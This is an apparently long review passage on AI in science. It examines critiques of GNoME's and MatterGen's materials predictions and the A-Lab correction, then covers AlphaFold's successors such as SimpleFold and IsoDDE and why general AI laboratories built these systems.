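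Some entries are obviously impractical. The list contains 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of the longest-lived form of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, so about 11% of the list depends on highly radioactive elements. Other entries are hard to believe. TbSmF₃₀ contains so much fluorine that some of it forms separate F₂ molecules inside the crystal, which does not happen in any known fluoride. In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, said that even high school students could see that another prediction, H₂O₁₁, looked wrong.

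The most damaging objection concerns disorder. In many real crystals, similar elements share the same positions at random. DFT normally assigns each atom a fixed place and calculates the energy at absolute zero, where disorder does not make a crystal more stable. In GNoME's TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions, although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. Cheetham and Seshadri expect them to mix. The compound would then have the same structure as La₂SeO₂, which chemists have known since 1960.

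A textbook formula shows how much the mixing matters. If two elements share a set of positions in proportions *x* and 1 − *x*, and swapping them costs no energy, the free energy per shared position changes by

$$\Delta G = k_B T\,\big[x\ln x + (1-x)\ln(1-x)\big],$$

where *T* is the temperature and *k_B* is Boltzmann's constant. For equal proportions at 1,000 kelvin (about 730 °C), the change is −60 meV. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ share positions, so disorder lowers the free energy by 24 meV per atom. That is more than twice the error of GNoME's network, and the DFT check does not correct it, since DFT leaves out the same effect.

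Cheetham and Seshadri looked for traces of this problem across the whole list. Placing similar elements on separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list, which cover about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in the main database of inorganic crystals, only one lacks a centre of symmetry, and it accounts for 1% of known structures. Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist at the University of Bayreuth, and his colleagues trained a model on experimentally determined structures to predict which compounds would be disordered. According to a 2025 news feature in Nature, the model classified 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds as disordered.

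The evidence on novelty is weaker. Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and traced every one to a known structure, usually a more symmetrical one. Ten is a small sample, and even if a quarter of the list had entirely new structures, a random ten would contain none about 6% of the time. Merchant and colleagues counted more than 45,500 new structure types, but that count may include ordered versions of disordered crystals. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some novel compounds, found most of the proposed compositions credible, and considered the underlying approach sound.

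DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the paper's claims and had deliberately put different elements into known structures. It later pointed out to Nature that GNoME had helped chemists make several previously unknown caesium compounds that might be useful in electronics and energy storage. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, a lead author who had since left the company, accepted that many of the ordered structures would probably turn out to be disordered. He described GNoME as a signpost to compounds worth investigating.

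Cubuk's description of GNoME is reasonable, and a new composition in an old structure can be valuable. But it is a much weaker claim than the one in the announcement, that GNoME had "multiplied the number of technologically viable materials known to humanity". Merchant and colleagues had screened the list for possible uses and picked out 528 candidate lithium conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri objected that these rely on ions that let lithium through easily but tend to break down in a working battery.

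### Duplicates and the calls for retraction

In December 2025, *Duplicate structures haunt crystallography databases*, a report by Chawla for Chemical & Engineering News, described calls for Nature to retract the GNoME paper. The evidence came from Vitaliy Kurlin, a mathematician at the University of Liverpool, whose group had developed a way to compare crystals by the distances between their atoms. The same crystal can look different in two computer files, because researchers can choose the repeating block in infinitely many ways.

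Kurlin's group found that more than 10% of GNoME's stable crystals may be near duplicates of existing ones, typically with an atom or two replaced. It also found 1,224 pairs, 43 triplets and one quadruplet of exact duplicates within the list. The exact duplicates make up less than 1% of the entries but are harder to explain. After GNoME replaces an element, the calculation should shift the surrounding atoms slightly, so two results should almost never match exactly.

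Repeated measurements of the same compound are useful to researchers, so duplicates in a database of measured structures aren't always mistakes. Johnson, Bruno and colleagues, who work for one such database, mention in their reply *Duplicate dilemma* that the database holds over 90 determinations of a single compound, ROY, which is famous for crystallising in many forms. But GNoME's list consists of supposedly new crystals, so duplicates make its total misleading.

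The duplicates justify a lower count and better checks, and they cast doubt on the GNoME paper's quality control. They do not affect its main technical result, the rise in the hit rate. In an April 2026 article, also titled *Duplicate dilemma*, Kurlin reports that Nature has corrected a companion paper on a robotic laboratory called A-Lab, but mentions no retraction or correction of the GNoME paper.

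### A-Lab and the meaning of "novel"

A-Lab is a laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California where robots mix powders, heat them and identify the products from the way they scatter X-rays. The first version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from DFT calculations. A-Lab worked out recipes using tens of thousands of published papers on making inorganic compounds, and changed a recipe if the product was wrong.

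Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues went through the products one by one and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They questioned how reliably it had identified its products. They also thought that in many cases it had targeted an ordered crystal but made a disordered one that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the project, disagreed. He told Nature that A-Lab had made the claimed compounds without having a recipe for them, and that researchers usually count a disordered version of a predicted crystal as a success.

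Szymanski and colleagues concede part of this in their 2026 *Author Correction*. A manual reanalysis of the X-ray data confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. According to the correction, "novel" meant that the compounds were new to the platform, not necessarily to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and by Kurlin's account the correction removes nearly every use of "novel" and "discovery".

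Robots still made about three-fifths of the compounds on a list without a recipe for any of them. This result is useful because it shows progress in automating synthesis, but it does little to show whether AI can find new materials.

### MatterGen's showcase compound

Whereas GNoME sorts through huge numbers of candidates, MatterGen, which Claudio Zeni and colleagues at Microsoft described in January 2025, generates crystals directly with a diffusion model. Users can specify a property, such as resistance to compression. Zeni's team used it to propose a very hard compound, TaCr₂O₆, and had it made. The product was disordered, but its measured resistance to compression was within 20% of the prediction.

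In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that the compound was not new. Chemists had reported a disordered oxide of tantalum and chromium in 1971 and worked out its structure in 1972. That structure was in the reference collection that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty, and three ordered versions of it were in the training data. The structure published as new looks different only because it is rotated by 90 degrees.

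The compositions differ slightly, with tantalum making up a third of the metal atoms in MatterGen's proposal and half in the 1971 compound. Juelsholt reanalysed Zeni and colleagues' X-ray data and estimated tantalum's share at 43%, which is closer to the old compound. The original analysis had assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is impossible and distorts the estimate. His own figure is uncertain too, because he lacked details of the instrument. But even if the proposal's proportions were new, it would be another composition in a series that chemists already knew. The 1971 compound is also harder to compress, at 181 gigapascals compared with 169.

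Such a failure does not mean that no new structures remain to be found. In *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), from Schoop's group, report a new structure type in two compounds, GdNiSn₄ and LuNiSn₄, which they found by making crystals without a computer prediction. When they gave the formulas to MatterGen and a rival model, DiffCSP++, neither reproduced the structure, even though it consists of two familiar layers stacked alternately. DFT puts GdNiSn₄ on the hull and LuNiSn₄ only 2.9 meV above it, so both would have passed the usual stability test if a program had proposed them.

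This is a single family of compounds, and Zhang and colleagues drew a limited number of samples from each model. But they found an error that could affect many predictions. An older experiment had assigned LuNiSn₄ the wrong structure, and the Materials Project database had repeated the mistake for several related compounds, so any model trained on that database learns the mistake too.

### Comparison with ion exchange

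In *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (2025), Szymanski and Bartel, who had both worked on A-Lab, compared four generative models with two baseline methods. One baseline was ion exchange, a standard way to propose new compounds, which replaces one or more elements in a known crystal with others that often occupy the same place in known crystals. It is a simpler version of the substitutions GNoME starts from. The other baseline randomly combined elements with known structures. Szymanski and Bartel took 500 compounds from each method that were not in the Materials Project, ran DFT on them and counted only those on or below the hull as stable. They then repeated the test on compounds that CHGNet, a fast network for predicting energies, had already predicted to be stable.

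| Method | Stable, no filter | Stable, after filter | New structure type, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random combination | 1.4% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Ion exchange | 9.2% | 15.2% | 0% |
| CrystaLLM | 2.4% | 17.0% | 1.0% |
| FTCP | 2.0% | 22.4% | 1.8% |
| CDVAE | 1.8% | 3.8–8.8% | 8.2% |
| MatterGen | 3.0% | 3.8–8.8% | 7.2% |

Without the filter, ion exchange produced three times as many stable compounds as the best generative model. MatterGen's developers had reported a higher success rate, about 38%, mainly because they counted everything within 100 meV of the hull as stable. Training MatterGen on more structures raised its success rate under the stricter threshold to 5.4%, still well below the rate for ion exchange.

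Unlike ion exchange, the generative models can produce new structure types, but none of the new types in the test was stable. With the filter, FTCP and CrystaLLM overtook ion exchange. FTCP was also the best at hitting a requested electronic property, with 61% of its compounds close to the target compared with 37% for ion exchange, but only 3% of its compounds in that test were stable.

The filter, a network that predicts energies quickly, helped every method, and GNoME's main contribution was a better network. But CHGNet's typical error was 47 meV per atom on compounds from ion exchange and about 155 meV per atom on those from MatterGen and CDVAE. Such a network is least reliable on unfamiliar structures, which are the ones a search for new materials must evaluate. Even a small average error can cause many false positives because most candidates lie close to the hull, as the public benchmark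 *Matbench Discovery* points out. GNoME avoids these false positives by running DFT on whatever passes the network.

### Many stability predictions, few useful materials

GNoME was superhuman in the volume of its stability predictions, since no group of chemists could judge a billion candidates. Earlier computer searches had a hit rate of about 1%. Merchant and colleagues also used the DFT results to train a second network that simulates how atoms move, and it often predicted correctly which of 623 unfamiliar compounds would conduct ions well. Kristin Persson, who directs the Materials Project and worked on A-Lab, told Nature that researchers who do not adopt methods like these within a couple of years will fall behind.

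Neither GNoME nor MatterGen has yet been shown to produce a new material that outperforms existing ones. The 736 matches show that some of GNoME's crystals exist, and the caesium compounds are only of possible interest. GNoME differs from AlphaFold partly in how it was scored. AlphaFold learned from measured structures and then passed a blind test against new measurements, whereas GNoME learned from DFT calculations and its headline hit rate measures agreement with DFT. Bostrom's worry about powerful search applies here in a mild form, since a search for crystals with low energy at absolute zero found thousands that meet that criterion but are of no use to chemists.

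GNoME needs no human language, and its network resembles those that simulate physical systems. Language helps with making the crystals, because chemists have recorded most of what they know about recipes in prose. A-Lab already drew on published papers for this reason. Cubuk has gone further by founding Periodic Labs, a Californian start-up that aims to have language models plan experiments for robots to carry out. Such a laboratory could learn from the results of failed and successful syntheses, which DFT cannot provide, but it would have to wait for the furnace to finish each one.

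## AlphaFold's successors and the move to general architectures, 2021–2026

Laboratories keep publishing new protein structures, so developers can test each prediction program against measurements that its training data did not include. That makes proteins a good field for testing whether a narrow system needs a specialised design. AlphaFold 2's designers built a lot of geometry into their network, and their ablations removed only one or two parts at a time. Other developers have since dropped more and more of these parts, and the simplest system is close to an ordinary transformer. But most of the structures used to train that system were predictions by AlphaFold 2 and its relatives, so it is hard to conclude that the specialised parts were never needed.

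### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

David Baker's group at the University of Washington published its own program, RoseTTAFold, in 2021. The review *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* describes it as a network with three tracks, for the sequence, the relationships between amino acids and the three-dimensional shape. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 on 70 proteins from the CASP14 contest, with a mean GDT score of 56 compared with 78. RoseTTAFold2 reached 74 in 2023, but by then AlphaFold 2's design was public.

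OpenFold, the open-source copy of AlphaFold 2, came much closer. Its developers trained it on 44 NVIDIA A100 chips, and *OpenProteinSet* reports a mean GDT score of 73.8 on 90 protein domains from the 2022 contest, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2. The difference is well within the margin of error. A group outside DeepMind could therefore reproduce the result with fairly modest hardware once it knew the design. But the copy still partly depended on AlphaFold 2, because OpenFold's developers used the original parameters to generate the 270,000 predictions for self-distillation and so avoid a complete run from scratch.

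### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 2 describes a protein as a chain of rigid amino acids, a description that doesn't work for drug molecules or ions. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) wanted one program to predict how proteins, DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules fit together. This gave them a practical reason to remove parts that worked only for proteins. They had also noticed that simplifying AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced its accuracy only slightly.

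AlphaFold 3 replaces that module with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to the positions of individual atoms. Removing a little noise requires the network to learn details such as bond lengths, and removing a lot requires it to learn the overall arrangement. The design has no built-in rule that rotating a molecule leaves its shape unchanged, so the network has to learn this from training structures presented in random orientations.

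Abramson and colleagues also cut the number of blocks that process the alignment of related sequences from 48 to four. The network then discards the alignment and works mainly on the pair grid. But AlphaFold 3 still needs the alignment, and its accuracy falls for proteins with few known relatives. AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes, shows a similar drop. AlphaFold 3 also keeps 48 blocks of pair processing, including the triangle operations, almost unchanged.

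AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than most specialised programs at their own tasks. On 428 complexes of a protein and a ligand (a small molecule that binds to it), it beat Vina, a standard program for fitting drugs into proteins, even though only Vina was given information from the measured structure. On RNA, it was less accurate than the best entry in the 2022 CASP contest, which had help from human experts.

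Removing the built-in knowledge also caused new errors. In 4.4% of the ligand predictions, AlphaFold 3 produced the mirror image of part of a molecule, even though its input included the correct version and the ranking penalised this mistake. It sometimes put two chains in the same place, and it tended to invent compact structures for disordered regions. Abramson and colleagues made these invented structures much rarer by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions, which usually show disordered regions as long, loose loops, to the training data.

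### Testing the triangle operations

The triangle operations, which help the network to keep distances consistent, are expensive because a protein twice as long has eight times as many triples to process. Ouyang-Zhang, Murugan and colleagues (2025), in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations*, tested which of them a network needs. They started with Boltz-1, an open system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) modelled on AlphaFold 3, and trained three versions on the same data:

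- the original, with triangle attention and triangle multiplication;
- Pairmixer, which keeps triangle multiplication but has no attention in its main stack of blocks;
- a plain transformer, whose main stack has no pair grid to update.

Pairmixer matched the original's accuracy with about a third less training time. The transformer did worse at every size tested. On 70 antibody-target complexes, the original and Pairmixer each produced an acceptable fit for 23%, and the transformer for 8%. The transformer scored higher than the others only on RNA, by a small margin and on just 27 structures.

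This is better evidence than results from switching off parts of a trained network, and it agrees with AlphaFold 2's own ablations, in which either kind of triangle operation could largely replace the other. *Match and Correct* (2026) bypassed both kinds together in a trained AlphaFold 2, one layer after another, and accuracy dropped suddenly around the thirtieth layer. The number of blocks seems less important. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) found a good compromise between speed and accuracy with 16 blocks of pair processing instead of 48.

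So a network with this amount of data does benefit from some built-in geometry, but it can get that from one fairly simple operation.

### SimpleFold

Wang and colleagues at Apple removed the triangle operations too. Their model, SimpleFold, has no alignment or pair grid and is built from the same kind of transformer blocks as text-to-image models. The protein language model ESM-2 first turns the amino acid sequence into a list of numbers for each residue, and SimpleFold uses these lists the way an image model uses a text prompt.

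SimpleFold generates the structure by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. If *x* is the true position of an atom and *ε* a random starting position, the training program places the atom at

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon,$$

where *t* runs from 0 to 1. The atom moves in a straight line with velocity *x* − *ε*, and the network learns to predict that velocity from the noisy positions of all the atoms, the sequence and *t*. Take a single coordinate that starts at 2 Å and should end at 10 Å. A quarter of the way through, it is at 4 Å, and the correct velocity is 8. Moving at that speed for the remaining three-quarters of the time adds 6 Å and brings it to 10. For a new protein, the program starts with random positions and follows the predicted velocities in small steps, with a little added noise.

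The largest version has 3 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues compared it with earlier systems on the 70 CASP14 proteins and on 183 generally easier ones from CAMEO, a continuous automated test. The table gives mean GDT scores.

| System | Source of evolutionary information | Structure network | CAMEO | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | Specialised | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Alignment | Specialised | 84.5 | 74.0 |
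| ESMFold | Language model | Specialised | 82.6 | 62.2 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Language model | General | 80.2 | 63.9 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Language model | General | 74.6 | 51.3 |
| RoseTTAFold | Alignment | Specialised | 71.5 | 56.2 |

SimpleFold reaches over 95% of AlphaFold 2's performance on most measures, but only on the easier test set. Wang and colleagues emphasise the 95% figure, but on the harder CASP14 proteins SimpleFold gets 82% of AlphaFold 2's score, and its median error is 3.9 Å compared with 3.0 Å.

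The comparison with AlphaFold 2 also mixes two changes, since SimpleFold drops both the alignment and the specialised network. ESMFold is a fairer comparison because it also uses ESM-2 in place of an alignment but keeps a specialised network. SimpleFold is slightly better than ESMFold on one test set and slightly worse on the other. With this input and enough training data, an ordinary transformer can apparently replace the specialised network, and most of the gap between SimpleFold and AlphaFold 2 probably comes from the missing alignment.

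SimpleFold can also produce different shapes for the same protein from different random starts, an advantage over AlphaFold 2, which gives one answer per protein. It was the best of the systems compared at finding both forms of proteins that change shape when they bind a ligand.

### Learning from AlphaFold's predictions

SimpleFold's training data included about 160,000 experimental structures. The largest version was also trained on more than 8.6 million predicted structures, so experiments supplied less than 2% of the total. The predictions came from the AlphaFold database and from the atlas Meta's researchers made with ESMFold, which had been trained on millions of AlphaFold predictions. A second stage of training used only the experimental structures and about 270,000 AlphaFold predictions.

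Distillation on this very large scale limits what SimpleFold can show about AlphaFold 2. SimpleFold shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the relationship between sequence and structure about as well as ESMFold's specialised network, but not that it could have learned the relationship from the data available in 2020. A team trying SimpleFold's design then would have had roughly 170,000 experimental structures and no AlphaFold predictions to add to them. Measuring 8.6 million more structures by X-ray crystallography, at the usual estimate of $100,000 each, would have cost $860 billion.

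Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the extra structures helped. They trained a 700-million-parameter version on experimental structures alone and then on three successively larger mixtures that included predicted ones, and accuracy tended to rise with the amount of data. AlphaFold 2's design needs much less data, since OpenFold, a reproduction of it, came close to its full accuracy with 10,000 experimental protein chains. Built-in geometry seems to partly replace the millions of examples that a general network learns from.

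A plain transformer might have produced its own extra training data, as AlphaFold 2 did, but this method works only if the first version is already accurate enough to make many good predictions. The comparison by Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues suggests that a plain transformer would have started out less accurate, though a larger one with a better language model might have caught up. SimpleFold's language model, ESM-2, learned from sequences alone, so that part of SimpleFold does not depend on AlphaFold. Training an ordinary transformer on experimental structures and its own predictions, with nothing from AlphaFold or its descendants, would settle the question, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

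The objection applies less to AlphaFold 2's structure module, because its developers had found it largely replaceable before any large collection of predicted structures existed. Most plausibly, some of AlphaFold 2's specialised parts were never essential, while others, probably including some form of triangle operation, made the first success possible with the data then available. Researchers in a field that has no AlphaFold to learn from shouldn't expect SimpleFold's approach to work.

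### IsoDDE and the open systems

AlphaFold 3 soon had imitators, including Boltz-1, Chai-1 from the company Chai Discovery, Protenix from ByteDance and a new version of OpenFold. *'An AlphaFold 4'*, a Nature news report reprinted by Scientific American, says that such systems have come close to matching it. The gaps between them vary by test. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (Aureka AI Research, 2026) compared several of them on 164 recent antibody complexes. Protenix found an acceptable fit for 50% of the interfaces, Boltz-1 for 25%, OpenFold3 for 22% and Chai-1 for 17%.

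In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a London drug-discovery company that DeepMind spun off, announced a successor to AlphaFold called IsoDDE (Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine). The company claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, a test that sorts protein–ligand complexes by how much they resemble the training data. It also reports that IsoDDE makes 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions for antibodies as AlphaFold 3, and that it estimates drug binding strength more accurately than the standard physics-based methods.

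The whole test has 2,600 complexes, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026), but the hardest part is small. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) could compare four systems on only 83 complexes from that part, with 90 ligands. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a doubling. If one system solved 25% of 90 cases and another 50%, the standard error of that 25-point difference would be about 7 points. A more serious concern is that the training data may have contained something similar to the test cases, and outsiders largely have to take the company's word that it did not.

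Isomorphic Labs' technical report, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026), reveals very little about how the system works. AlQuraishi, who had reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, was especially impressed by the results on unfamiliar molecules and told Nature that the company "must've done something pretty novel". If he is right, outsiders cannot tell whether the novelty lies in a more general design, a more specialised one or better data. No one appears to have independently replicated the ligand result.

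The closest attempt is Aureka's own system, OpenDDE, released with its code in July 2026. It found an acceptable fit for 66% of the interfaces in the antibody test. Its developers claim accuracy comparable to IsoDDE's, although their own antibody comparison still shows a gap. Unlike SimpleFold, OpenDDE keeps the triangle operations. It also triples the information stored for each pair and adds training penalties for surfaces that fit together badly. Training took about 414,000 chip-hours, most of them on 400 chips over six weeks. Aureka does not claim to match IsoDDE on ligands, and its developers found that success with protein interfaces is a poor predictor of success with small molecules, so their antibody results can't confirm Isomorphic's main claim.

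## Why these systems came from general AI laboratories

Most of the best-known systems described so far came from companies that also build general-purpose models or sell the chips for them. DeepMind made AlphaFold, GraphCast, AlphaTensor and GNoME, Meta made ESM-2, Microsoft made MatterGen and Aurora, Huawei made Pangu-Weather, and NVIDIA made FourCastNet. Universities, drug companies and weather services had worked in the same fields for decades and knew far more about them. If the newcomers did better because of something that only general AI research provides, slowing general AI would also slow much of this science, but if they did better because of how they organised the work, other institutions could copy them.

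Much of the evidence concerns proteins, because Mohammed AlQuraishi, who later reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, wrote an essay soon after each of the two contests DeepMind entered. He had just done badly in the first contest himself when he wrote *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), so he had good reason to look hard for what DeepMind had and his colleagues lacked. He calls parts of the essays gossip and armchair sociology.

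### Computing power

AlQuraishi writes that after the 2018 contest, many academics consoled themselves by attributing AlphaFold's success to the resources of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The training figures only partly support this explanation. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), he called the computing used for AlphaFold 2 a lot by academic standards but unsurprising for the problem, and he then believed that training had taken several weeks rather than eleven days. OpenFold's developers and Keisler both used modest hardware, and Griffin and colleagues describe some leading protein-design models as relatively small.

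But these figures leave out the experiments that failed. AlphaFold 1's developers first tried more complicated methods, such as assembling a protein from fragments proposed by a generative network. They discovered only halfway through the contest that simply adjusting the shape step by step was enough. AlQuraishi doubts they would have found this without the staff and computers to try many ideas quickly.

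Predictions also took a lot of computing power at first. AlQuraishi reports, citing DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, that AlphaFold 2 used between 5 and 40 graphics chips for hours or days on each protein in the 2020 contest. The version published the next year needed about a minute on one chip for a medium-sized protein. Computing power therefore seems to have mattered more for finding a good design than for using one. Large models of protein and DNA sequences are different, because a training run like Evo 2's costs about $10 million even when the design is known.

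### One salaried team with one problem

In 2018 about ten people at DeepMind beat dozens of academic groups at predicting protein structures. AlQuraishi thought those groups had a few hundred researchers between them. He guessed that half of AlphaFold 1's advantage came from a few simple ideas and half from the engineering of its network. Universities were weak at this engineering because they rarely employ well-paid software engineers to work on research.

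Academic groups already had many of the ideas, but no single group had them all. Jinbo Xu's group predicted distances between residues, as AlphaFold 1 did, but fed them into a rather basic folding program. Yang Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding program but predicted only which residues touch. AlQuraishi thought combining the two might have rivalled AlphaFold 1. But both groups were competing in a contest held every two years and kept their methods to themselves until it was over, while DeepMind's researchers could share what they learned with each other as they went.

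By 2020 AlQuraishi considered organisation the most important factor after the talent of the particular people involved. Students and postdocs leave a university laboratory after a few years, and they need papers that establish their own names. DeepMind's researchers stayed in the same job for years with little administration to do, and the summary of AlphaFold 2 that they submitted to the contest listed 18 joint first authors. Griffin and colleagues also say that letting a small, close team concentrate on the problem instead of on authorship was key to AlphaFold 2. DeepMind has an interest in praising its own management, so the agreement of AlQuraishi, a competitor, makes the claim more credible.

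Drug companies had plenty of money and motive, but these were not enough. Some also had private collections of crystal structures that rivalled the public archive for certain protein families. Yet AlQuraishi says they spent almost nothing on better prediction methods. He blames their focus on individual drugs, which also made them unattractive to the best machine-learning researchers.

An organisation does not have to work on general AI to employ a team like this. ECMWF, a public weather service, built AIFS with its own staff. Griffin and colleagues point to new institutions such as the Arc Institute, and to "focused research organisations", which take on a single problem too large for a university group and not profitable enough for a company. Such teams are hard to fund. AlQuraishi thought that Google valued DeepMind mainly as a source of ideas for the rest of the company. Google could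 therefore fund protein research for years without expecting to earn anything from proteins. Few other employers of machine-learning researchers could afford to do that, and Google had no obligation to continue.

### Methods from games and text

The clearest cases of borrowing are AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, which reused AlphaZero's method, and ESM, which reused BERT's. DeepMind's fusion project depended on a reinforcement learning algorithm that, according to Griffin and colleagues, had just come out. It also needed a fast, accurate simulator that the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne had just finished, so the general method alone would not have been enough.

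The borrowing is less clear for AlphaFold 1. It predicted a probability for every possible distance between each pair of residues and used all of these probabilities, whereas Xu's program kept only the most likely distance. AlQuraishi noticed a resemblance to earlier DeepMind work on reinforcement learning, in which a program predicts the whole range of possible rewards instead of an average, but he did not know whether that work had inspired AlphaFold 1's approach.

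The laboratories published most of their methods, so outsiders could use them too. Xu's group showed what deep networks could do for protein structure in 2016, two years before AlphaFold 1. AlQuraishi and John Ingraham's group each built a network that went directly from the sequence to the finished structure well before AlphaFold 2 did. Neither was competitive, because both used much less evolutionary information. Inventing the transformer and AlphaZero took general AI research, but a capable group elsewhere could learn to apply them. Working in the same building as the inventors probably gave a real but temporary advantage.

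### Problems with a clear score

AlQuraishi inferred that DeepMind looks for problems that offer a public splash, a clear measure of success, a difficulty that lies mainly in machine learning, and plenty of representative data. Protein structure prediction had all four. Griffin and colleagues give a similar account, but instead of a splash they list "root node problems", whose solution opens up whole new branches of research. They add that a problem should allow partial success, because a team that gets no signal from its early attempts cannot improve. In their example, a weather forecasting team began by trying to improve on a few variables, such as surface temperature, and only later tested the model on more than 1,300 measures.

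John Moult, who co-founded the protein contest, told Scientific American that DeepMind had picked a problem where it could find out "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, 2026). He thought the company wanted to prove its success to itself as well as to the world.

DeepMind chose these problems because it wanted a clear test of success. That test doesn't explain why DeepMind won, since every other entrant faced it too. AlphaFold is a misleading example for sciences without such a test, because DeepMind would probably not have chosen to work on them.

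AlQuraishi used these criteria in 2020 to predict what DeepMind would do next. He expected it to turn to complexes of several proteins, then perhaps to proteins with DNA, and then to drug molecules, where commercial interests might keep the results secret. After that, he saw no problem big enough for the whole team and thought it would split up among smaller projects. This was a good forecast. AlphaFold 3 covered proteins, DNA and drug molecules together, Isomorphic Labs has kept the design of IsoDDE secret, and the AlphaFold team has dispersed.

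### How much is publicity?

People may also notice a scientific advance more when a famous company makes it. Academic groups raised the best scores between the 2014 and 2016 contests by about as much as DeepMind did in 2018, and from a lower starting point, but AlQuraishi recalls few if any headlines about it. A list of famous systems will therefore include too many from companies. It will also leave out the companies' failures, since outsiders usually hear only about the approach that worked.

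Publicity cannot explain AlphaFold 2's success, though. It gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets in a blind test, whereas AlphaFold 1 had been best on about a third. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and AlQuraishi had not expected most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s.

Outside protein structure, the companies' lead was smaller or shorter. Keisler's weather model nearly matched ECMWF's months before Huawei and DeepMind introduced their systems, and Kauers and Moosbauer beat one of AlphaTensor's results within days. In materials science, ion exchange did better than MatterGen at producing stable compounds, and publicity probably accounts for a good deal of GNoME's reputation. The pattern to explain is therefore mainly one exceptional lead in protein structure and several cases where a company was a year or two ahead or merely better known.

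### Being first and catching up

Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew whether existing data and methods were enough to solve protein structure prediction. AlQuraishi thinks this uncertainty separates scientific problems from engineering ones. An engineering problem may take enormous effort, but experts know which pieces they need. A group that hopes to be first has to pay good people for years to try things that may never work. Its followers know that success is possible, and if the group publishes its design, they also know what to build.

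Academic groups have caught up quickly when they had a design to work from. A university system called trRosetta, very similar to AlphaFold 1, appeared before the next contest. OpenFold and the open imitations of AlphaFold 3 came later. IsoDDE, whose design is secret, has been harder to match. Catching up therefore seems to depend more on whether the design is published than on belonging to a general AI laboratory.

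A general AI laboratory did make the first success come sooner. AlQuaraishi guessed that academics would have needed another five or six years to match AlphaFold 2, but he admits that his forecasts have been poor. In 2018 he thought that even predicting the overall shape reliably might take four years, and DeepMind got the details right in two. If his later guess is roughly correct, accurate structure prediction would have arrived in the second half of the 2020s without DeepMind. In this case, slowing general AI would probably have delayed a useful tool by some years, which is serious but much less so than losing it.

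AlQuraishi would rather have AlphaFold 2, but he argues that the slower route would also have had some benefits. Over ten years, many laboratories would have published ideas that might have helped with other problems, whereas a fast, focused team publishes one polished answer and makes the alternatives hard to justify.

### What became of the ESM team

Meta cut its protein group in 2023. The researchers clearly had more work to do, because they went on to build better models elsewhere. The cut is therefore evidence that Meta had other priorities.

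The EvolutionaryScale team's history is weaker evidence about whether narrow work can pay for itself. The team first tried working as a company but now belongs to the non-profit Biohub. One of Biohub's two funders is Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, so the work still depends indirectly on Meta's profits, though no longer on its research plans.

### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. Moon's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (2026) repeated the news on 29 July, but its headline exaggerates, because the database of predicted structures and the prediction server are still available. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* (2026), DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects over the past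 year, and nearly a quarter of its full-time authors had left. A spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the moves were more than a year old. The team seems to have dispersed gradually before the newspapers reported it.

One reading is that the team had finished its task. Debora Marks, a Harvard biologist whose work helped prepare the way for AlphaFold, told Scientific American that she would have done the same, and asked why anyone would carry on when they were "already done". Some of the staff moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics and Isomorphic Labs, which fits this reading because all of these are still specialised science.

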